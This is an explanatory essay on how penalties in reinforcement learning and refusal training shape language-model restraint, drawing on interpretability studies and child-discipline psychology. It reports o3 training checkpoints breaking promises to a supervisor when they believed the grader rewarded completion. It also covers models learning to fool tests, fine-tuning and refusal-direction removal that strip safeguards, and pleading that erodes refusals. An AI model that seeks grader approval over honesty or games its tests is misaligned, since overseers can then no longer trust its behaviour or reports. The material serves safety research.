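| After three penalties on the open lie | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| After one penalty on the open lie, then one on the misleading appeal | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

After three penalties, open lies have almost disappeared, but the probability of some kind of deception is still 0.90, as it was at the start. A trainer who counted only open lies would wrongly conclude that deception had fallen sharply.

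Penalising the misleading appeal as well does not immediately solve the problem, because the second penalty pushes most of the probability back to the open lie (last row). But adding this penalty does change the average direction of learning. If only the open lie brings −1 and the other options bring 0, the average change to the logits from the starting point is −0.24 for the open lie, +0.18 for the misleading appeal and +0.06 for the honest appeal. If both kinds of deception bring −1, the average changes are −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, so only the honest appeal's logit rises, and over many updates the honest appeal will become the dominant choice.

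Using the average reward as a baseline speeds this up. With both deceptions penalised, that average is −0.9 at the start, so an honest appeal with a reward of 0 has an advantage of +0.9. One honest appeal then raises the probability of honesty from 0.10 to 0.28. But the system must first write an honest appeal, and at the start it does so only one time in ten.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this shift of probability the squeezing effect. It finds that after a penalty the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains probability, and that the effect is worse when the penalised output was already rare. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning for language models, where penalties on improbable words concentrate probability on the word that was already most likely. This helps when the most likely response is a sound refusal, but if it is a harmful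 answer in acceptable language, penalising rare mistakes will make that answer even more likely.

A penalty also has little effect when the system is almost sure to take the penalized action. If the open lie had a probability of 0.99, its logit would fall by only 0.01. A penalty that would noticeably weaken a mild bad habit can therefore leave a strong one almost unchanged.

The example gives each action its own logit, but in a neural network the same weights contribute to many outputs. A penalty on open lies could therefore also make misleading appeals less likely, if the network computes the two in similar ways. How much this helps depends on which internal features refusal training alters, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic. It does show that unless the network generalises in this way, penalising one kind of harm raises the probability of whatever else the system was already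 inclined to do.

### Training on mistakes alone

Several teams have tested what a model can learn from penalties alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. One version of the model learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. Two more learned from both, one with GRPO and one with another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

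The team then measured how often the models solved new problems in 1 to 256 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The results on the MATH test set were as follows.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
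| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Learning only from mistakes nearly matched the standard algorithms with one attempt per problem and beat them with 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it raised the single-attempt score from 6.1% to 10.0% and the 256-attempt score from 46.7% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the second gain is two problems.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the same redistribution of probability as in the fundraising example. Their version of the update differs slightly, but it also raises the other options' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. A model pretrained on mathematics already gives the right answer a reasonable probability, so when training suppresses a wrong answer, some of the probability goes to the right one. They conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and do not teach it new behaviour. How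 well penalties produce restraint therefore depends heavily on pretraining. Penalties on harmful answers should work well if the most likely alternative is acceptable, but badly if it is a subtler version of the same harm.

Their measure counts a mathematics problem as solved if one of 256 attempts is right. When the request is for a phishing email, even one harmful answer in 256 is a failure, because a fraudster can keep asking, as the reporter did with Grok. Training on mistakes alone keeps a model's answers varied, which helps it find solutions it would otherwise miss but could also leave it with a small, lasting chance of complying with a harmful request.

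*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison on three models and found that the results depend heavily on the model. Training only on wrong answers helped the mathematics model, but less than training on both right and wrong answers. It damaged the reasoning of a second model, which had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The third, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability away from likely words without favouring any in particular. When trained only on right answers, the same model began to guess answers without working them out.

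Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, looked for a way to keep the benefits without this drift. They distrusted positive rewards because a program that fails a test certainly has a bug, but one that passes may still be wrong. On one set of programming problems, about 21% of the solutions that passed the public tests were wrong, and on another about 65% were. Rewarding every passing solution would teach a model to fool the tests. Safety graders probably face a similar problem, since it is easier to spot a harm in an answer than to establish that there is none.

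Their method therefore only penalises. The penalty on an answer fades once the answer is rarer than in the original model. The penalty also shrinks when few answers in the group pass the tests and disappears when none does, because the model has then produced no better answer to shift probability towards. Averaged over five benchmarks with 16 attempts per problem, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. On a single attempt at one of the programming benchmarks, however, GRPO scored 37.2% and the penalty-only method 26.9%, barely above the original model's 25.0%. A chatbot user ordinarily sees one answer, so the single-attempt figure is at least as relevant to restraint. The method also did less well on mathematics problems with the larger of the two models. There the model checked its own answers and caught only about 9% of the wrong ones.

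Most developers combine penalties with rewards, and the two may interact. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated whether the penalty part of the update at earlier stages of training made the fully trained model's answers more likely. When models trained on penalties alone, the penalties made those answers more likely, steering the models towards a stable result. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the model towards its final answers while the penalties pushed against them, which kept alternatives open. If this holds for safety training, rewards for good answers would mostly determine what a model does in place of harm. However, the team did not test refusals, and some of its models were very small.

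### Stored predictions of punishment

Some learning systems do store an estimate of what an action will cost them. In Q-learning, the system keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s′ is the situation that follows, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the difference between the system's new estimate and its earlier prediction. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally experiments with others.

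In the fundraising example, a Q-learning system penalised for open lies would learn a value near −1 for them, while the values for misleading and honest appeals would stay at 0. Misleading and honest appeals would therefore be tied, however common the misleading ones had been before. If misleading appeals also raised more money, and the trainers rewarded money, the system would choose them because of that reward.

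Q-learning and policy-gradient systems also respond differently when penalties stop but learning continues. Each unpunished open lie would move the Q-learning system's estimate from −1 back towards 0, so its restraint would fade as its prediction became accurate. If it never tried the lie again, the estimate would stay at −1. A policy-gradient system that told an open lie and received exactly the expected reward would not change. It has no prediction to correct, and the probabilities that earlier penalties lowered stay where they are until a later reward changes them.

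The palms of Lykken's participants sweated before a shock came, which showed that they expected it. A Q-learning system has a rough counterpart to this fearful expectation in its value estimate, although that estimate combines punishment with every other consequence in a single number. A policy-gradient system can avoid an act without representing the penalty at all. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, but training uses those predictions only as a baseline, and the policy does not use them to choose actions. A large language model might still come to represent what its graders penalise, because doing so can help it score well, but the update rule neither requires this nor rules it out.

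### Limits on harm

With an ordinary penalty, trainers have to decide how much reward a harm is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on harm instead. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it formally, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is no more than a limit d. The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit back into a penalty, whose size λ the training program adjusts:

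max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Suppose the delivery robot may average at most one collision per hundred trips. While it averages three, the training program keeps raising λ, so each collision lowers the robot's score more. When collisions fall below the limit, λ falls too. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) notes that λ can reach zero, which removes the penalty. Another collision then doesn't lower the robot's score unless it brings the average back over the limit.

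The trainer uses the multiplier λ, but the robot's policy does not contain it. The robot has no access to its value unless someone includes it among the inputs. When training ends, the trainer discards λ, and the robot keeps the weights that the rising and falling penalties shaped. The word "constraint" here describes the problem the trainers are solving, so it leaves open whether the finished robot has an internalised inhibition or an external constraint.

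The limit also applies to an average, so a robot could meet it by driving carefully on most trips and recklessly on a few. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that the method often breaks the limit during training, because the current value of λ may be too low to make the safe policy the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions directly, and says that physical systems often need such safeguards as well. A stricter method, Constrained Policy Optimization, tries to keep the cost within the limit at every update, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that this takes more computation.

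The same approach works for language models. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) treats alignment as maximising a reward while meeting separate safety requirements, each with its own multiplier. This prevents a very helpful answer from outweighing a harmful one during training, provided the safety measure detects the harm. If the measure scored a misleading appeal as honest, the appeal would count as harmless whatever the value of λ.

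### Do trained systems seek reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea, often used to describe reinforcement learning, that training teaches a system to want reward. He limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. If training did teach a system to want reward, a penalised system would avoid harm in order to avoid penalties, and its restraint would be an external constraint by definition.

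Turner argues that a reward update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at the time are about rubbish and bins, so those grow stronger. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it still has no reason to press the button itself, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to pursue updates. A robot that cares about tidying even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about something else.

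Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not mainly pursue it.

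Applied to penalties, the argument implies that a penalised system may have become less inclined to do what was penalised without aiming to avoid penalties. This is consistent with internalised inhibition but doesn't make it likely, since the system may have learned to avoid only the appearance of fraud in an email.

Turner allowed for exceptions. If a system already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, receiving reward will strengthen that habit. He also wrote that training on many different tasks could favour reward-seeking, because a concern with reward would help on all of them, while a concern with rubbish would help on only one. And he said he had not yet analysed pretrained language models, which are now the most important case. Pretraining exposes these models to text about rewards, graders and AI training before they receive their first reward, so they may already have a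 tendency to reason about what a grader will reward, which training could then strengthen.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. These versions had received no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that does what its developers intend will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the team changed the models' beliefs to tell the two apart.

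The team trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The team put the preferences in training documents because a model might recognise a statement of them in the prompt as a test. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

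The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 9% after learning that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change was the drop to 9%. Its honesty seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would be rewarded. In simpler tests, such as whether a model would follow the coding style preferred by users or by the grader, the grader's influence also grew during training, though the size of the trend varied by test.

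These results weaken the case for applying Turner's argument to large language models, but they don't overturn it. He denied that reward would be a system's *primary* aim, and his test was whether the system would choose getting reward without completing the task or completing the task without getting reward. The o3 experiment did not include that choice. The team's definition also includes models that satisfy a grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The saved versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

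They do show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes a grader rewards, which is close to the definition of an external constraint. Penalties may be a poor remedy because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training against a reward-seeking model's bad behaviour may only update its beliefs about what graders reward in that setting.

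## What refusal training changes inside a language model

Refusal training could change how a model represents a request, so that it represents a request for a phishing email as harmful rather than as just another writing task. Or it could leave that representation unchanged and attach a new response to it. The difference matters for the choice between inhibition and constraint, because restraint that depends on the harm itself requires the model to have a representation of harm that affects whether it refuses.

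Researchers can't settle this from the text of a refusal, so they examine the model's internal activity. A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present, and they can also strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model behaves differently. They need the second test because a signal can be present without restraining behavior, as Geurts and colleagues suspected of their offenders' response to the bitter cue.

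### Toxicity that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT2-medium, a small text predictor, before and after preference training. They found patterns in its weights that make insults and swear words more likely when the text activates those patterns. They then trained the model by direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

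The toxic patterns were still there, and the rest of the weights had barely changed. Together, many tiny changes across the layers shifted the model's activity away from the states that trigger those patterns. A small edit to the weights brought toxicity back to 0.458, slightly above its starting level.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small because preference training holds a model close to its original behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the standard result for training of this kind. If training reaches its optimum, the new policy π* is the original policy π₀ with its answers reweighted:

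π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model would write the phishing email nine times in ten and refuse otherwise, and the trainers give a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With β at 0.2, the probability of a refusal is multiplied by about 148 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the model still complies about 6% of the time. With β at 0.1, it complies about 0.04% of the time, and no finite reward would reduce that to zero.

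The formula covers only the probabilities of answers, so a network could satisfy it by changing either how it perceives the request or how it responds. Lee and colleagues found a changed response, but they studied a model that had learned to avoid rude words, which is quite different from refusing to help with fraud. A capability that survives training is not evidence against inhibition, since a considerate person still knows plenty of insults.

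The reward also combines many properties of an answer in one number. If the preferred answers in a dataset are warmer or more elaborate than the rejected ones, as well as better, the model may learn to be warmer or more elaborate. Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, left a model easier to talk out of its safeguards than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Later training can therefore unintentionally weaken restraint that the model learned in earlier training.

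### Restraint in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. They worked mainly with Gemma and Llama-2, two families of open models. Training makes an opening such as "I can't help with that" very likely, and once a model has begun to refuse, it will most likely continue refusing. But if the response begins without a refusal, the training does much less to stop the model from completing it.

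This looks more like a habit of refusing than an objection to fraud, since someone who objected to defrauding pensioners would presumably still object halfway through writing the letter.

Yet training on preferences doesn't always produce shallow restraint. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training material in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the individual tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models also stayed safer when something carried an answer past its opening. Their restraint extends further into the answer, but it could still be restraint towards certain kinds of text.

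A model can also start to refuse and then comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 110 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, after further training on harmful examples had damaged its safeguards. They recorded how likely the model was to start with a refusal. That probability was above 90% for 32 requests, and on 22 of those the model started to refuse but then produced harmful content.

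### One direction for refusal

The best-known result on how refusal works inside a language model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The team studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and derived a single direction from the difference. Suppressing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

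Suppressing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities, so refusal seems to be a fairly self-contained part of these models. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points, perhaps because that test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

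Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what the direction represented. It could be refusal, or it could be harm or danger, in which case a model without it would comply because it no longer detected anything wrong with the request. The yoga answer is consistent with both interpretations. Adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal, and the model then gave the usual sort of reason for it.

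Later work has found more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests too vague to answer. Each category had its own direction, and the safety categories' directions were closer to one another than to the rest. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful requests but also of harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, along with others that shape the style of the refusal.

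### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether recognising harm and refusing are the same thing inside a model. They used open chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which comes after some fixed markers that the chat software adds.

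The models' mistakes, in which they accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones, helped show whether their internal activity followed harm or refusal. At the end of the user's request, activity mostly followed harm. Harmful requests that a model went on to accept looked like other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse looked like other harmless ones. By the end of the markers that follow the request, activity mostly followed what the model was about to do. The accepted harmful requests now looked like harmless requests that the model accepts, and the refused harmless ones looked like harmful requests that it refuses.

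From these two points the team obtained a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which had little in common in Llama 2 (a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical). To test what each direction does, they asked the model whether a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Strengthening the harmfulness direction pushed the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

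The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. A direction that makes a model answer that switching off the lights could cause harm probably does represent harm. But "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced that answer directly, hiding a change in the model's judgement.

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate, one could be damaged without the other. Zhao and colleagues trained their models further until they accepted harmful requests, and the harmfulness signal on those requests stayed almost the same. Tian and colleagues found something similar in three models that write code. After further training on harmful examples, the models complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet a simple classifier trained on their late-layer activations rated a random harmful request as more harmful than a random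 harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before the further training.

Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of a model, so their results show that the information was still available. They do not claim that the original safety mechanism survived. A classifier can also succeed by using information that the model itself ignores. Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their intervention changed the model's answers.

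*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer the longer a harmful answer continues, but only at particular places. When the researchers inserted, partway through an answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, the activations at those markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones much better than the activations at the words of the answer did. A model may therefore be able to recognise that its answer is harmful but not do so as it writes. Similarly, the psychopaths in Newman's experiments could learn from punishment if a pause made them attend to it.

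Models also sometimes fail to recognize that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify the harmful requests that each model had accepted. It identified 94% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Some attempts to get around safeguards lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasion sometimes lowered both signals, so the model registered a harmful request as harmless.

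All the models in these two studies had already been through safety training. Their representation of harm could have come from pretraining, which includes much writing about crime and injury, or safety training could have created or sharpened it. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the representation through the stages of training to find out.

### An inhibition or an added response?

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models compute a refusal differently when they don't know the answer than when giving it would be improper. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request was unanswerable, for instance because it concerned a fictional person, and one was improper because it concerned a real and sensitive target. The other two were near copies that a model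 should answer. The team tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, both as released and after extra training in the two kinds of refusal.

Son and colleagues compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety. For each kind, they calculated the direction from answerable requests to refused ones. The two directions were most similar a quarter to halfway up the stack of layers, where their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Features specific to each kind became prominent mainly in the upper layers, where refusals from ignorance aligned with uncertainty and refusals for safety aligned with safety and policy. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

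That order does not settle whether refusal is an added response, because the general commitment to refuse may already reflect the harm. Son and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues found harm represented most clearly at an earlier token. A model could represent the harm there and pass the result forward to the last token. If instead the model commits to refusing before it represents the harm, the harm can hardly be the reason, and the order would fit an added response.

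Refusing for safety also seems to involve something that refusing from ignorance lacks. A classifier trained to separate improper requests from their harmless copies was 80% to 86% accurate on the unanswerable requests, but one trained on the unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the improper ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Every inhibition works through some mechanism, and interfering with that mechanism weakens it. When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues switched off a small region of rats' brains, the rats became less reluctant to shock their neighbours, but this doesn't show that the reluctance was an external constraint. Similarly, researchers can easily remove a model's refusal while leaving its recognition of harmful requests in place. This is the usual argument for calling refusal an added response, but on its own it doesn't establish that. It is more useful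 to ask what triggers refusal in normal use.

In Llama 3, registering harm is enough to cause a refusal, as an internalised inhibition requires. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the harmfulness direction on harmless requests, the model refused as many as 94% of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, however, strengthening that direction produced far fewer refusals than strengthening the refusal direction did. When the models wrongly refused harmless requests without this intervention, the harmfulness signal was low, so something else must have triggered those refusals, most likely a word like "kill".

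It is also unclear what kind of harm the harmfulness direction represents. Zhao and colleagues derived it from requests that other researchers had labelled harmful, so it might represent the kind of thing that people forbid. The experiment with the lights suggests that it is tied to the idea of causing harm, which is closer to what inhibition requires. But a model can classify a phishing email as harmful without representing a frightened pensioner, and the harmfulness direction isn't an emotion vector for her fear. The harmfulness direction also varied with the type of risk, whereas the refusal direction was much the same for all types. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned in detail what is dangerous and then learned one general way of declining.

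### Eagerness to please

If a model detects that a request is harmful but complies anyway, another disposition may be overriding its tendency to refuse. One candidate is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which might lead a model to write a phishing email because the user clearly wants one.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether making models less sycophantic would make them refuse more. They used three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, they found the feature that was most active in sycophantic answers compared with independent answers to the same questions. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, artificially supplying the sycophancy feature throughout training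 and removing it afterwards. The idea was that if the feature was already supplied from outside, training would build less of it into the model's weights.

In the largest model, this method lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same examples, but refusal of 296 plainly harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Supplying random features instead could improve refusal just as much.

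The results changed when the team added about a sentence of pressure to the same requests, appealing to the user's trust or disappointment. Ordinary training on the sycophantic answers had made the models much worse at refusing under pressure, but supplying the feature during training prevented much of that decline.

| Model | Change in refusal under pressure after ordinary training on sycophantic answers | Gain over ordinary training when the feature was supplied |
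|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −7.8 points | +17.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 points | +14.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.7 points | +26.4 points |

The gains may be overstated, because the team chose which trained versions to test under pressure and some of the training settings were exploratory. Still, the contrast makes sense. A plain request for a phishing email puts little pressure on a model to please the user, and whether it refuses depends on how it has learned to treat such requests. When the user pleads, refusing also means disappointing someone, which is easier for a model with a weaker tendency to please people.

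The sycophantic models may have detected that the request was harmful and complied anyway, but Wang and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they did not measure whether the models detected the harm. A measurement like Zhao's, taken with and without the pressure, would show whether a plea lowers the harmfulness signal or only the refusal signal.

### From the form of the request to the content of the answer

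Ordinary refusal training rewards the decision to refuse or answer, so it does not discourage dangerous detail once a request looks innocent. OpenAI's safe completions training instead penalises answers for what they would enable someone to do.

Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. If someone asks how thieves steal cars, a step-by-step guide might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is completely safe but not very useful, so it might get 0.2. A general account of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get 0.6. If the trainers subtract the average of these three rewards, about 0.27, the guide gets a large penalty and the bare refusal gets a small one. This training favors the most useful answer that stays safe, and makes both dangerous answers and curt refusals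 less likely.

Under OpenAI's old rules on wrongdoing, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice for wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. Under the new rules, it has to consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving instructions, solving a practical problem or revealing sensitive data. The wording of a request still matters somewhat. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

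When GPT-5 was asked the pyrotechnics question in the engineering wording that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures and offered fire-safety standards and a list of questions for the manufacturer. But its displayed reasoning was about whether the instructions were "highly actionable", a phrase from the rules, and did not mention anyone who might be hurt.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches more widely, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and a reasoning model to grade the answers. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. These models differ in many other ways, so the team's comparison of two models that differed only in safety training is better evidence. In that comparison, the model trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests but slightly less safe on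 malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model simply declined.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. We would expect this if training had tied restraint to the amount of harm. A model that has learned to avoid dangerous detail may leave some of it out even when it misjudges the request, whereas a model that only decides whether to refuse has no further restraint once it decides to answer.

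OpenAI designed the method, wrote the rules and built the graders, so a model could have done well by learning OpenAI's idea of a safe answer. The team therefore had people who had not seen the rules compare answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of answers from the model trained on safe completions to be safe, compared with 87% from the model trained to refuse. The model trained on safe completions also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the model learned more than the wording of the rules.

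Yuan and colleagues examined the models' answers but not their internal activity. To score well, a model might have learned to predict what someone could do with its answer and to hold back accordingly, which would tie its restraint more closely to its representation of harm. Or it might have learned which kinds of detail graders mark down. The fundraising emails that GPT-5 wrote after a tester added "Please help" are easier to explain if the model had learned what graders mark down, because every sentence in them was acceptable and the harm lay in what a fraudster could do with them.

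## How trained systems behave when the penalty is absent

Researchers can test whether restraint depends on a threat by withdrawing the threat. Psychologists did this with children and toys in the 1960s.

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children aged about four at Harvard's preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then told the child not to play with the second favourite and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild threat, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe threat, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child received both threats, on average 45 days apart.

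No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, but the two threats had different effects on how the children ranked the toys the second time.

| | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked the toy less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row comes from a later session in which the experimenter simply took the toy with him. Going without a toy seems to make children want it more, and the severe threat didn't counter this. Aronson and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that don't fit together. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone because of a weak threat has no good reason to, and can supply one by deciding the toy isn't much fun. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, gives a simpler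 explanation called self-perception, in which children work out what they like partly by noticing what they do.

The experiment measured liking rather than restraint, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after 45 days. Jonathan Freedman studied behaviour in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He forbade schoolboys to play with an attractive robot, again under a mild or a severe threat, and gave them another chance several weeks later with the threat removed. According to Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, 77% of the boys who had received the severe threat then played with the robot, compared with 33% of those who had received the mild one. The severity of the threat made no difference when an adult had stayed in the room during the first session, so the effect apparently depended on the boys resisting on their own.

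In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper forbade children to play with a toy, using either a mild or a severe threat. Three weeks later, he had them play a game in which they could win prizes by lying about their scores. Children who had left the toy alone under the mild threat lied less than those who had left it alone under the severe one. Their restraint extended to behavior that the first session had not forbidden.

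However, a weak threat is not always better. *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 experiment in which Allen and Allen forbade children a toy without explanation. Afterward, preschoolers liked the toy less, but fourth-graders liked it more.

### Discipline that points to the victim

Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, thought that the content of discipline mattered as well as its force. When a boy hits his sister, his parent could smack him or take the toy away, which Hoffman called power assertion, or point out that she is crying because he hurt her, which Hoffman called induction. He thought a child needs some pressure to make him listen, but that too much makes him worry about himself. Induction draws the boy's attention to his sister's distress and his part in causing it, so that his sympathy becomes guilt. Later he remembers the message better than who gave it, and the guilt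 comes to seem his own.

Hoffman's account resembles Blair's, but in Hoffman's the parent points out distress that the child might miss. An explanation can also cover victims who are out of sight, such as a pensioner who will open a fraudulent email next week.

In a 1967 study of seventh-graders by Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein, middle-class children whose mothers often used induction and seldom asserted power scored higher on several measures of conscience, including guilt and consideration for others. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families, and fathers' discipline was largely unrelated to children's scores. Krevans and Gibbs (1996) found that children whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more helpful, and that their greater empathy could account for their greater helpfulness. In Elizabeth Gershoff's 2002 review of 88 studies, corporal punishment was associated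 with more immediate compliance but less moral internalisation.

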